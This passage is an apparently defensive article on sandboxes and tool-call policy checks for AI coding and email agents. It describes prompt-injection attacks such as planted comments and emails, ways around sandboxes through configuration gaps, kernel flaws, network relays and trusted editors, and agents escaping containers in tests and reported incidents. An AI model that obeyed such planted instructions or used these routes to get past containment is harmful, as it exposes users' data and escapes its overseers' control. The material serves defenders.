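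Separate sandboxes probably suit a service with a few fixed tools better than a coding agent, which chooses its commands as it goes. A developer can specify in advance that an email tool needs only the mail server, but it is much harder to predict what the agent's next shell command will need.

### What a sandbox costs

Sandboxing usually adds little running time. Wang and Zheng timed a command that only prints a word. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds, for a total of about 6. Docker, the most common container system, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock, or roughly a quarter of a second. These are medians of 20 runs on one modest workstation, and Wang and Zheng were testing their own tool. They also list start-up times of about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor, but did not test either.

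Maiti reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and makes sequential file reads 20 to 40% slower. These figures deserve less weight than their precision suggests, because Maiti doesn't describe a benchmark and the company's agents had not been running on gVisor, which was still the target of its migration.

| What was slower | Reported cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
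| Starting a command in Sandlock | About 5 ms | Wang and Zheng's test on one workstation |
| Starting a command in Docker | About a quarter of a second | The same test |
| Opening a connection in gVisor | 2 to 5 ms | Maiti's report, without a described benchmark |
| Reading files in sequence in gVisor | 20 to 40% | The same report |

The model itself takes much longer, at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds per response according to Maiti. Suppose a task needs 40 commands and the model takes two seconds to choose each one, for a total of 80 seconds. Starting a new Docker container for every command would add about 10 seconds, and Sandlock would add a fifth of a second. A harness that keeps one container open for the whole session has the start-up delay only once. Narasimha mentions that cloud services can also start a pool of sandboxes before anyone needs them.

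Maiti argues that slower file reads hardly matter either, because the agent spends its time waiting for the model. That may be true of an agent that mostly answers messages, but a coding agent also waits for builds and test suites. If a ten-minute build spends a third of its time reading files in sequence, a 20 to 40% penalty adds 40 to 80 seconds. Wang and Zheng's results suggest a similar difference between workloads. Sandlock ran the Redis database at full speed, but when it had to check each small network message individually, a round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. The extra 35 microseconds is negligible next to the wait for a model, but it would noticeably delay a program that exchanges millions of such messages.

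Sandboxes cause more trouble by breaking tools than by slowing them down. In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker doesn't work. On a Mac, some command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may fail to verify secure connections. Plain SSH and most database drivers ignore the settings that direct traffic to the proxy, so they can't connect even to a site that the user has allowed. Cursor had the same problem when it designed its sandbox, and reports that many commands need unexpected privileges even for basic build and test steps.

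Users can work around these failures by exempting a command from the sandbox, but an exempted command runs with their full permissions. If a developer exempts `docker compose`, which starts containers according to a file in the project, the agent can edit that file and then run the command outside the sandbox. Working around an incompatibility can therefore create a security problem, so it is worth the effort to write a narrow exemption.

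Setting up the sandbox takes some work too, particularly on Linux, where both Claude Code and Codex rely on bubblewrap. Recent versions of Ubuntu stop bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs. Anthropic's instructions exempt only bubblewrap from this restriction. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives a command that lifts it for every program on the machine, which is quicker but removes a protection unrelated to the agent. On Windows, Codex has its own sandbox, but Claude Code has one only in WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

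A sandbox can also make it harder for companies to monitor their computers. Many run security software that watches every process on an employee's computer, and this software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

In return, users see fewer permission prompts. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that the sandbox had cut Claude Code's prompts by 84% in its own internal use. The company repeated the figure in May 2026 without giving a sample size or describing the tasks. A large drop is plausible, since one of the sandbox's two modes approves sandboxed commands automatically. But the figure covers only interruptions and doesn't show that sandboxed users came to less harm or judged the remaining prompts more carefully. Anyone who turns on the sandbox today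 will probably see a smaller drop, because auto mode already handles many of the prompts.

### What products do by default in 2026

The leading coding agents all offer a sandbox, but not all of them enable it by default. The table lists the defaults given in each maker's documentation and the month that documentation describes.

| Product | Sandbox | Where commands can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
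| Claude Code (October) | Off until the user turns it on | If on: the project folder and a temporary folder | If on: nothing until someone allows a site |
| Codex on the user's machine (June) | On | The project folder and temporary folders | Off |
| Codex in the cloud (June) | On, in a container that OpenAI runs | Inside the container | On during set-up, then off |
| Cursor (November) | On for shell commands that can work within its limits | The project folder and temporary folders | The built-in list of sites |

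Codex has the strictest defaults of the three on a user's own machine. It recommends a read-only mode for folders without version control, where a bad edit would be harder to undo. For web searches, it uses an index that OpenAI maintains, so the agent doesn't fetch live pages that an attacker may have just changed. OpenAI does not let its own staff run Codex without a sandbox, and connections to unfamiliar sites need approval.

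Anthropic has made a reviewing model the default in Claude Code and the sandbox optional. If a user chooses the sandbox but a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, unless the user or an administrator has configured it to stop instead. An organisation that relies on the sandbox would do well to change that setting.

Cursor combines the two approaches. Since May 2026, its recommended default has run shell commands in the sandbox where it can and sent most other calls to a reviewing model. If a command fails because of a sandbox restriction, the agent can ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, and the same model reviews the request. Cursor's cloud agents work on dedicated machines and never ask for approval. Zed, another code editor, also sandboxes its agent's terminal by default and blocks network requests until the user approves them.

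Companies can also rent an agent whose loop runs on the supplier's servers while its tools run on the company's own machines, in which case the company has to build the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises running the tools in isolated environments such as virtual machines, using separate environments for users who must not share data, and allowing outgoing traffic only to approved addresses. A company that skips these steps and runs the tools on an ordinary server has direct execution, even though the agent's loop runs on the supplier's servers.

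## Where do sandboxes fail?

Anthropic has spent more engineering effort on containing its agents than on any other defence, and reports that many of its most surprising security failures were in containment.

Most sandbox failures have one of four causes: careless configuration, an unpatched flaw in the kernel or container software, a gap in the network filter, or a trusted program outside the sandbox that acts on files the agent has written. The first two can let the agent escape, while the last two can let it cause harm elsewhere without leaving the sandbox or breaking any of its rules.

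### Careless configuration

A container has few connections to the host until someone adds them. Docker's *17,600 Actions* advises refusing several kinds of connection unless a job explicitly needs them. These include folders mounted from the host, direct access to devices such as disks, unrestricted access to the host's sockets (the channels programs on one machine use to communicate), and privileged mode, which removes most of a container's restrictions.

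Docker's socket is among the most dangerous to share. It carries commands to the background service that creates containers, which usually has administrator rights, so anything that can send it commands can use those rights. Developers often have a good reason to share it anyway, because tests that start their own containers won't run without it.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model found a service left exposed on the host and used it to read protected files.

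Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford built 18 tests, each with a deliberate way out of a container. During development, the models found four unintended routes, two of which relied on default login credentials for the virtual machine around the container. These specialists were looking for this kind of error and still missed some, so a developer who sets up a sandbox in an afternoon will probably miss a few too.

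By 2026, the strongest models could escape from containers that Marchand and colleagues had deliberately built with known weaknesses. Such tests don't measure how well a correctly configured and patched container would prevent escapes. The researchers also told the models to escape, and nobody was monitoring the machines or trying to stop them.

Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026) describes a smaller test that did include well-configured containers. Escape, the security company that ran the test and sponsored the article, put agents in nine containers with a configuration mistake and two that it had hardened, one of them with gVisor. In 63 runs with four models, no agent escaped from a hardened container, although three of the models escaped from at least eight of the other nine.

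This is good evidence that configuration matters, since the same models succeeded or failed depending on the settings. It is weaker evidence that the hardened containers are secure, because Escape limited each attempt to $2, and Marchand and colleagues found that models escape more often when they can use more computation.

Vendors can also make configuration mistakes, which then affect every user. Pillar Security, which sells security software for computers that run agents, found one in Antigravity, Google's coding agent. On a Mac, Antigravity uses Apple's Seatbelt with a profile that allows everything except a list of forbidden operations. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that the list left out some operating system features through which code could run outside the sandbox. Denylists of shell commands have the same weakness. In both cases an allowlist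 is safer, although it will sometimes break a build.

### Flaws in the kernel and the container runtime

A correctly configured container can still fail if the software that enforces its limits has a flaw. That software includes the host's kernel and the *container runtime*, the program that sets up a container's namespaces and starts its first process.

A flaw in the runtime can expose the host even when users have configured their containers correctly. A well-known example is CVE-2024-21626, which affected runc, the runtime used by Docker and many other container systems. Some versions before 1.1.12 could leave a reference to a host directory open while starting a container, and a malicious image could use it to reach the host's files. The maintainers released a fix in January 2024, so users who have updated are no longer exposed to this flaw.

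Updates can't fix flaws that nobody has reported. In 2026, Tencent reported CVE-2026-74580, a flaw that had existed for about nine years in the Linux kernel component that handles input and output for virtual machines. It lets an ordinary user gain administrator rights, and in one configuration it lets a virtual machine write into the host program that runs it. Tencent found it with the help of an AI system built to search for kernel bugs, so more old flaws will probably come to light.

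Careful configuration can protect against some of these flaws before anyone discovers them, because attackers can't reach a flaw through a device or system call that the sandbox withholds. On four of the five Linux distributions Tencent tested, any user could reach this flaw only because the distribution had left a device open to everyone, according to Help Net Security.

The software behind virtual machines has flaws too. Vercel, a cloud company, rents out sandboxes that run code in Firecracker virtual machines. Firecracker relies on KVM, the part of Linux that provides virtualisation. In October 2026, Vercel's chief executive confirmed that a researcher in its bounty programme had found a previously unknown flaw in KVM. According to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026), the researcher said the flaw gave code in a virtual machine full control of the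 host. As of October 5, Vercel had not published the affected versions or patch details.

In interim advice published in August 2026, the NCSC warned that autonomous agents could find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The agency therefore recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration. Its scale for isolating computation runs from no isolation, where the agent shares a machine with other work, to dedicated hardware.

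A container alone is a weak boundary because it is a single layer that one kernel flaw or bad setting can remove. If the container runs inside a virtual machine, an attacker usually needs a second flaw to reach the host. NVIDIA likewise recommends giving the sandbox its own kernel. For particularly high-risk work, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment, with all the necessary tools and information downloaded in advance, the most robust choice. It also advises separating the agent's execution from supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

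The agency issued the advice after a series of incidents at AI laboratories. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that agents being tested for hacking ability had found a flaw in their sandbox, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026) also mentions an incident with Anthropic's models.

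In a similar-looking incident at AISI, a model under test acted on GitHub without authorisation. This was not a sandbox escape, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. The network rules permitted the connection, so more isolation between the model and the host would have made no difference.

### Gaps in network filtering

A network filter can also let traffic through that its designers meant to stop. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, describes several ways this happens, writing for Vercel:

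- A sandbox that is otherwise disconnected can still look up domain names, as in the escape of OpenAI's research agent.
- A user leaves the allowlist empty, expecting it to block everything, and the software treats the empty list as no restriction at all.
- The program that checks a site's name and the proxy that makes the connection interpret the name differently, so the check approves one site and the proxy contacts another.
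- A trusted service, such as a package site, passes data on to somewhere else.

The virtual machine can work perfectly in all four cases. Tuttle argues that the security boundary therefore has to include every permitted destination.

Vercel's own firewall avoids some of these problems. Like Tracekit Box's proxy, it runs on the host and controls both name lookups and connections. For an encrypted connection, it reads the site's name from the unencrypted opening message, checks the name and the IP address, and normally leaves the rest encrypted.

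The firewall can determine which site a connection names, but usually not what the connection contains or what the site will do with it. Several sites can also share one server, and Vercel warns in its documentation that an allowlist controls the name given in the connection, not which of those sites receives the request.

In October 2026, the security startup AIR reported a way around the firewall that used an approved site as a relay. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes the demonstration, which used a specially made digital certificate, a file that normally helps prove the identity of a person or a computer. When an approved server received the certificate, it sent the stolen information along with a request to a server the attacker controlled. The sandbox communicated only with the approved server, so its logs would have looked normal.

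AIR's chief technology officer, Niv Hoffman, told Smalley that Vercel did not yet know how to fix the flaw and needed time to work it out. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley, so this account comes only from AIR. AIR found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in an attack, but could not rule it out.

The flaw is hard to fix because someone else's server makes the connection to the attacker's address, so adding that address to a blocklist would not help. Other sandboxes that pass encrypted traffic to approved sites could plausibly have the same problem, since the weakness lies partly in how those sites handle certificates.

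Until Vercel has a fix, customers can limit the damage from a leak. Tuttle recommends allowing only the connections a task needs, for example to one storage folder instead of a whole cloud provider, and removing access to package sites after installation. Vercel's firewall can also add credentials to requests after they leave the virtual machine, much as Tracekit Box does, although the agent could still leak the project's source code.

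### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

Suppose the developer with the failing test now runs the coding agent in a sandbox with no network access and no view of the home directory. The stranger's planted comment can no longer get the agent to send the API key. Instead, the stranger uses the comment to ask the agent to add a command to a settings file in the project, supposedly to make the tests run faster.

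The sandbox allows this because the agent needs to edit the project. Later, the developer's code editor reads the settings file and runs the command. The editor runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full permissions, so the command can read the key and send it to the attacker. The agent has followed the sandbox's rules throughout, and neither the sandbox's kernel nor its network filter has failed.

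Pillar Security found several real examples of this pattern. In July 2026, Cohen and colleagues published seven findings about Cursor, Codex, Antigravity and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. One concerned Antigravity's Seatbelt profile, and the table lists the other six.

| Product | What went wrong | Outcome, according to Pillar |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The agent could alter the project's copy of the Python interpreter, and the editor's Python extension then ran it outside the sandbox | Fixed |
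| Cursor | The agent could write Git settings in a folder that the sandbox's rules did not recognise, and the editor's Git extension acted on them | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The agent could write a hook, which then ran outside the sandbox | Fixed in version 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| Antigravity | The agent could write a task file that the editor later ran | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
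| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could send commands to Docker's background service | Fixed |
| Codex | A Git command was on the list of safe commands because of its name, but could do harm with certain arguments | Fixed in version 0.95.0, and OpenAI paid a bounty |

Most of these programs worked as designed. Editors have long read project files to learn how to build and test a program, which was fairly safe when a person had written or at least looked at those files. Now an agent that reads text from strangers can write the same files in seconds.

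In the Docker finding, the agent sends a request to a service that already runs outside the sandbox, instead of leaving a file for another program to find. Package managers, build services and local databases can create similar openings if they accept requests from the agent and have more access than it does.

Google gave both Antigravity findings a lower severity because it considered them difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to trick the user, or the user would have to trust a repository containing planted instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google patched neither, and that Pillar disputes Google's reasoning because trusting unfamiliar repositories is an everyday risk for developers.

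A sandbox is meant to limit the damage when a model follows a planted instruction. Google is right that these attacks need more than a flaw in the product, since the model also has to follow the instruction and may not. That difficulty might justify fixing other bugs first, but the sandbox still fails to limit the damage when the model does follow the instruction, and it is normal for a developer to open a stranger's project.

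Pillar sells a product that watches for trusted programs acting on files that an agent wrote, so it has a commercial reason to present the problem as widespread. The fixes from Cursor and OpenAI are good evidence that the individual flaws were real, but the findings don't show how often attackers use them.

### Treating everything that leaves as untrusted

These failures suggest treating files from the sandbox as untrusted, even if the user asked the agent to write them. Protecting configuration files is a sensible start. Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring explicit approval whenever an agent creates or changes a file that can make a program outside the sandbox run code, such as an editor task, a hook or a Git setting. Claude Code's sandbox and Tracekit Box already protect some of these files.

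A list of protected files can have gaps, just like a list of forbidden commands. Cursor's sandbox had rules for Git's usual folder, but Git can keep its settings in a folder with another name. A new editor extension can also let a previously harmless file start a program.

Restricting the programs that read the files is a more reliable fix. Cohen and colleagues suggest running helper programs under the same limits as the agent where possible, and preventing editors from automatically running programs they find in a project. If the Python extension runs inside the sandbox, a tampered interpreter can't do anything that the agent couldn't already do. Some extensions will stop working, however, for the same reasons that build tools fail in sandboxes.

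Neither fix covers the code that the agent was asked to write. The developer will probably run the failing test once the agent has corrected it, and a test can contain any command. It is safest to run the tests inside the sandbox too, and to read the changes before running them anywhere else. The same applies to a company's build server, which often runs new code automatically and may hold the credentials for publishing it.

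### What a defender can check

A defender can check the sandbox's configuration by running two commands inside it, one that tries to read a dummy file placed outside the permitted folders and one that tries to connect to a site that isn't on the allowlist. Both should fail. This also shows whether the sandbox is running at all, which Claude Code doesn't guarantee by default. Updates and new exemptions can change the result, so the checks need repeating.

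Patch levels are easier to look up, but the host's kernel, the container runtime, any virtual machine software and the agent itself all need checking. An up-to-date container image does not protect a host that still has an old version of runc.

Even a reputable site on the allowlist can let stolen data out. If anyone can open an account there, an attacker can collect the data from it. If the site fetches other addresses on request, it may pass the data on, as the approved server did in AIR's demonstration. The defender needs to check each permitted destination for both risks, which is much easier when the allowlist is short.

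The outside programs take the most work, because few people keep a list of everything that reads a project folder, including editor extensions, Git tools, hooks and build servers. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking vendors whether a product can tell the user's files from the agent's, and what it records when a trusted program runs something the agent wrote. A developer can also test an editor by adding a task to the project from inside the sandbox that only creates an empty file, then opening the project as usual and checking whether the file appears.

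## What can stop a harmful action that the sandbox has to allow?

For example, an email assistant might run in a virtual machine that has no flaws, contains none of the user's other files, and can connect only to the user's mail provider and to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The user asks the assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The tasks are to summarise the latest emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. In one of those emails, a stranger tells AI agents to forward the whole inbox to the stranger's address.

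If the model follows that instruction, it calls the tool for sending email, the tool contacts the mail provider, and the stranger receives the inbox. The sandbox is designed to allow this connection because the assistant needs the mail provider for its job. Keeping the mail password outside the virtual machine doesn't prevent this, since a hijacked assistant can use the account without seeing the password.

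This example adapts one from *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025). The same problem arises whenever an agent has to pay bills, publish code or change a booking. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes an agent that may spend at most $100 per payment and tries to spend $500. A sandbox lets the request through because the payment service is a permitted destination. Wang and Zheng accept that confining a single process can't separate private data, untrusted text and outside communication when one step of a task needs all three.

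Removing the email tool would work for Alice's list, which only needs Slack, but the user's next request might be to reply to Bob by email. The right limit depends on what the user asked for and who will receive the message, and a sandbox doesn't have that information.

### Rules for each tool call

A policy check can apply rules that name a tool and set conditions on its arguments, such as "send a Slack message only to alice". These rules are more reliable than command denylists because a tool call has separate, named arguments.

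Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. The agent receives an error message with the reason, so it can continue with the rest of the task. Writing rules by hand for every request would take too long, so a language model writes them and revises them as the agent learns more. For Alice's list, this happens in four steps:

1. From the user's request alone, the model allows only a search for Alice's email.
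2. The to-do list arrives. The model proposes to let the agent read recent emails, look up the user's Slack name and post a message.
3. The lookup returns the name "alice", and the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient.
4. The recent emails arrive, including the stranger's. If the stranger's instruction fools the model, it proposes to allow sending email.

Progent compares each new set of rules with the old one using an SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold. The new rules take effect automatically only if they allow no calls that the old ones didn't. Any other change needs approval, so a hijacked model can't quietly give the agent more permissions.

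The solver can detect that an update would add permissions, but it can't determine whether they should be added. The proposals in steps 2 and 4 both add permissions because of something in an email, and whoever reviews them has to recognise that only the one in step 2 serves the user. Approval prompts have long had this problem, although it comes up less often here. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

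Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in tool results while an agent does banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that follows planted instructions much more often than newer models do. With Claude Sonnet 4, the AgentDojo rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%, so a check prevents fewer attacks when the model already resists most of them.

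Shi and colleagues approved every new permission automatically in the test that produced the 1.0% result, to imitate a careless user, so the result provides little evidence about the solver. It mainly shows that the model writing the rules seldom proposed what the attacker wanted. The rate was 2.5% with the initial rules and no updates, and zero when a careful person reviewed each expansion of permissions. Attacks aimed at the rule-writing model raised the rate only slightly.

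*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that automatic updates depend on a model to filter out hostile instructions. The point about updates seems to concern an earlier version of Progent without the solver, but it still applies to any user who approves everything.

### Testing a check on payments

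The Open Agent Passport uses fixed rules instead. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops it, describes the passport as a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. Before each tool call, the harness requests a decision from the checking software. The call is refused if the passport doesn't cover the action, the call exceeds a limit, or the software can't find the relevant rules. A decision takes about 53 milliseconds, which is short compared with a model's response time.

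The best-known evidence comes from a public contest to talk a banking agent into making transfers. Contestants succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under a strict one. Rashidi cites this drop but cautions that it assumes the enforcing software is intact. A more serious problem is that the strict policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0. It would have blocked an honest customer's payment too, so the result shows only that the software enforced a total ban. Contestants also chose which policy to attack, so the two groups may have differed.

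*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a fairer test, which replayed the contestants' attacks on 14 models. At three of the levels, the passport permitted payments to only some recipients. Without the check, money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, no money went to a forbidden recipient in any of 69,297 runs, and 25,370 of those runs still included a payment to a permitted recipient.

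In 112 of the 140 failures, contestants typed a fake approval of the recipient that looked like output from the bank's verification tool. Some models treated it as real. The checking software was unaffected because it compares the actual recipient with the list and doesn't use the conversation.

The models alone failed in only 0.18% of runs, so the check had few transfers to stop. The experiment included no legitimate requests, so it did not measure how often the check would obstruct ordinary customers. Uchibeke points out that a payment to a permitted recipient may still be one the attacker wanted.

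Checking calls one at a time may also let an attacker who can't get one large transfer approved make a series of small ones instead. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a similar check that runs on a separate machine. It treats both this problem and the risk that a compromised harness skips the check as weaknesses of the whole approach. Uchibeke plans to address the small transfers by keeping a running total for each agent.

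### Permissions for MCP servers and browsers

A check on tool calls can't control what a tool's code does after it receives a permitted call. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an MCP server for Google Maps whose code secretly replaces Google's address with an attacker's, even though the model's request looks normal.

AgentBound has each MCP server declare the permissions it needs, such as reading files or using the network, much as a phone app requests access to the camera. The user then approves particular folders and sites, and a container enforces those choices. AgentBound therefore sandboxes each server, with limits based on the server's declaration.

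In tests, it stopped the fake maps server from contacting the attacker. It couldn't stop an attack by a server for telling the time, whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different tool. The transfer used a permitted connection and only the recipient was wrong, so a rule on the recipient, of the kind Progent uses, could have caught it.

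Few servers have such declarations today, so Bühler and colleagues had a model write them from the servers' source code. They asked the developers of 96 servers about the results and report 80.9% accuracy, but that works out at only 17 acceptances among 21 settled answers. A comparison with declarations two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers is more informative. The two versions agreed on 96.5% of entries, and most of the differences were permissions the model had left out. Such an omission might break a server, but it wouldn't expose the user's files.

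Browser agents need a different kind of check, because their tool calls are often clicks at screen coordinates. A rule about coordinates would be useless, since the same spot might open an email on one page and delete it on another. Blocking the tool for opening a web address isn't enough either. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *ceLLMate* that an agent barred from going directly to a site could reach it through a search engine.

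Their system checks the web requests that the clicks produce. A website publishes a map of its requests that shows, for example, which one places an order. The site also supplies ready-made policies, such as one that caps each order at a chosen amount. A model selects the policies for a task based only on the user's instructions, and the user confirms them. A policy can also limit the number of orders, since an agent with a $50 cap per order could otherwise place two orders of $49.

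Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, a site for sharing code. ceLLMate blocked all 12 and made pages take 7.25% to 15% longer to load. Every script tried something that the policy forbade, so this is good evidence that ceLLMate enforces its policies, but not that the policies cover every kind of harm. For instance, the agent's task allowed it to comment on a bug report, and ceLLMate doesn't check the contents of comments. A hijacked agent could post private text from the project in a comment that outsiders can read.

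### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

The checks described so far look at what a call would do but don't record which document supplied each argument. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, keeps that record. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent between two models, one that plans and never sees untrusted text and another that reads untrusted text and has no tools.

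Suppose the user writes "Send the report to the address in this note", and the note came from outside the company. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The planning model sees the request and the list of tools, but not the note. It writes a short program:

```
note    = read_file("note.txt")
address = ask_reader("Find the email address", note)
report  = read_file("report.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
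```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the note and labels the text as untrusted.
3. The interpreter gives the note to the reading model, which returns an address. If the note also says to delete the user's files, the reading model may be fooled, but it can't call a tool or add a line to the program. It can only return a wrong answer.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the note. The report has its own label, which lists who may read it.
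5. Before sending the email, the interpreter passes the tool's name, the arguments and their labels to a policy, a small function that allows or refuses the call.

The attacker can't add an action, but may still have chosen the address. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a planted instruction can't alter an email's subject or body, while the recipient remains untrusted because it came from someone else's text. The policy then determines what happens to the report:

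| Policy for sending the report | If the note is honest | If an attacker wrote the address |
|---|---|---|
| No rule about recipients | The right person receives it | The attacker receives it |
| The address must not come from untrusted text | CaMeL refuses | CaMeL refuses |
| The recipient must already have permission to read the report | A colleague with access receives it, but a new customer doesn't | CaMeL refuses, unless the address belongs to someone with access |

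The strictest rule blocks the user's request because the user asked for an address from the note. The rule about readers suits an internal report but would block a first email to a customer. In that case, the user could read the note and type the address into the request, which would make the address trusted. CaMeL can flag an address as doubtful, but someone still has to decide what to do about it.

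### What newer tests of CaMeL found

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent gives work to others. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it separately. The tests included no policies on data, so these rates measure only whether an attacker could change the agents' actions.

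Despite the low 0.2% rate, a gap remains. One agent can copy text from a database into its instructions to another agent, whose planning model then treats the text as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a working attack of this kind on a system in which every agent followed CaMeL's rules. Their remedy, which sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, reduced the rate to 0.0%. Agents completed somewhat fewer tasks with it, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

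In *ToolFence*'s (2026) AgentDojo tests, CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add warnings to the prompt, partly because its planning model has to write a whole program.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to examine what the labels add. In one example with two models but no labels, the reading model can copy a user's private notes into a reply, which the program then sends. With labels, the interpreter never sends that reply. The refusal may still reveal the notes if the attacker can see the refused call and its arguments, but showing only the name of the refused tool is safe.

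The proofs also show that labels must sometimes cover the program's choices as well as its data. Suppose a program emails "yes" to a stranger if a private note mentions a merger, and otherwise does nothing. The word "yes" came from the planning model and has a clean label, yet the stranger learns that the note mentions a merger.

CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the whole task. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the planning model's program before any of it runs. A company could require, for example, that an agent get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT explores the possible paths through the program and, if one breaks the rule, returns that path to the planning model so it can correct the program. It treats loops cautiously, so it rejects some safe programs. CaMeL's ordinary checks still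 handle facts that emerge only while the program runs, such as who may read a particular file.

### Harm that follows the rules

Suppose the user asks for the total of this month's invoices. An attacker could put text in an invoice that causes the reading model to report the wrong total. CaMeL would pass that total on without breaking any rule, because the user asked for a number from those documents.

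Shi and colleagues say Progent does not aim to stop a similar attack, in which a seller manipulates an agent into choosing its product from several valid options. They removed two tasks of this type from AgentDojo, arguing that an attacker who controls a hotel's listing could change the facts in it, which would mislead a person as well. This argument is fair for false facts, but it is less convincing when the listing contains instructions that would sway a model but that a person would ignore.

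A mistaken policy causes a different kind of failure, because software enforces it as reliably as a correct one. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumed an honest policy author and did not address mistakes in writing the policy. In one of Meng and colleagues' tests, the user wanted a sofa costing less than $300 added to a wish list, but the model chose a policy for adding items to the shopping cart. The models they tested chose the right policies for more than 94% of tasks of each type, but the errors gave some tasks too few permissions and others too many.

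Meng and colleagues reply that choosing from ready-made policies is easier than writing new ones, and that the user confirms the choice. Shi and colleagues report that adding hand-written rules reduced attack success on ASB to zero, but whoever wrote those rules knew which tools to trust. Ordinary users may do worse, as the rule-writing group did in Yan's experiment.

The hardest tasks for these designs are those whose steps depend on untrusted text, such as completing Alice's to-do list. CaMeL's planning model can't read her email, so it can't plan the work it describes, and showing it the email would remove the protection. Coding agents face this problem constantly, because the next command often depends on the last error message.

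The designers have proposed several ways to handle such tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. The planning model writes a program in advance, with branches for different situations. An attacker can't add a branch, but Meng and colleagues note that an attacker can alter the screen so that the agent takes the wrong branch. Progent lets the agent ask for more permissions during a task. ceLLMate grants no permissions when the request is something like "follow the commands on this website".

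Each of these measures limits the agent's independence. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect this loss to shrink as models improve, because a stronger planner can work within tighter constraints. That seems likely for tasks whose steps a good planner could foresee, but a stronger planner won't help when the steps exist only in a document it must not read.

### Why an agent needs both a sandbox and policy checks

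Policy checks work poorly on general-purpose code because the command that starts a program reveals little about what the program will do. Hostile code can also rename a forbidden program or write its own version, as Wang and Zheng point out, so it needs a sandbox.

An outside service, such as a bank or mail provider, runs on somebody else's computers, so the user can't put it in a container or restore an earlier copy after a mistake. The user's best chance to prevent harm is to check the request before the agent sends it.

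Policy checks also depend on the sandbox, because their guarantees hold only if every action passes through them. If the email assistant has an unrestricted shell, a hijacked model may be able to edit the policy file, or find the mail password and contact the provider without using the email tool. A sandbox can prevent both by keeping the policy and the password out of the model's reach and blocking direct connections.

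For the failing test, a developer could let the agent run any command in a sandbox with no network access, and give it a separate tool for uploading its changes. That tool would run outside the sandbox and hold the login. A policy check could allow uploads only to a new branch (a separate line of changes) in the same repository. A hijacked agent then couldn't send the code to a stranger's repository or overwrite the main version. It could still upload harmful code to the new branch, so its changes remain untrusted, like anything else that leaves the sandbox.

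## How do agents come to act on information that has changed?

A policy check runs shortly before the action it permits, and the time between them is the *check-use window*. A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) bug occurs when the information checked changes during this window and the system still acts on the old result.

The model's own decisions have the same weakness. An agent may read a price, decide to buy, and click the button after the price has gone up. In this case, the agent's reading of the page is the check, and the mistake can happen even when there is no policy check or attacker.

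### The classic file race

Security researchers were writing about TOCTOU bugs in file handling by 1996. Suppose a program runs with administrator rights but opens files on behalf of ordinary users:

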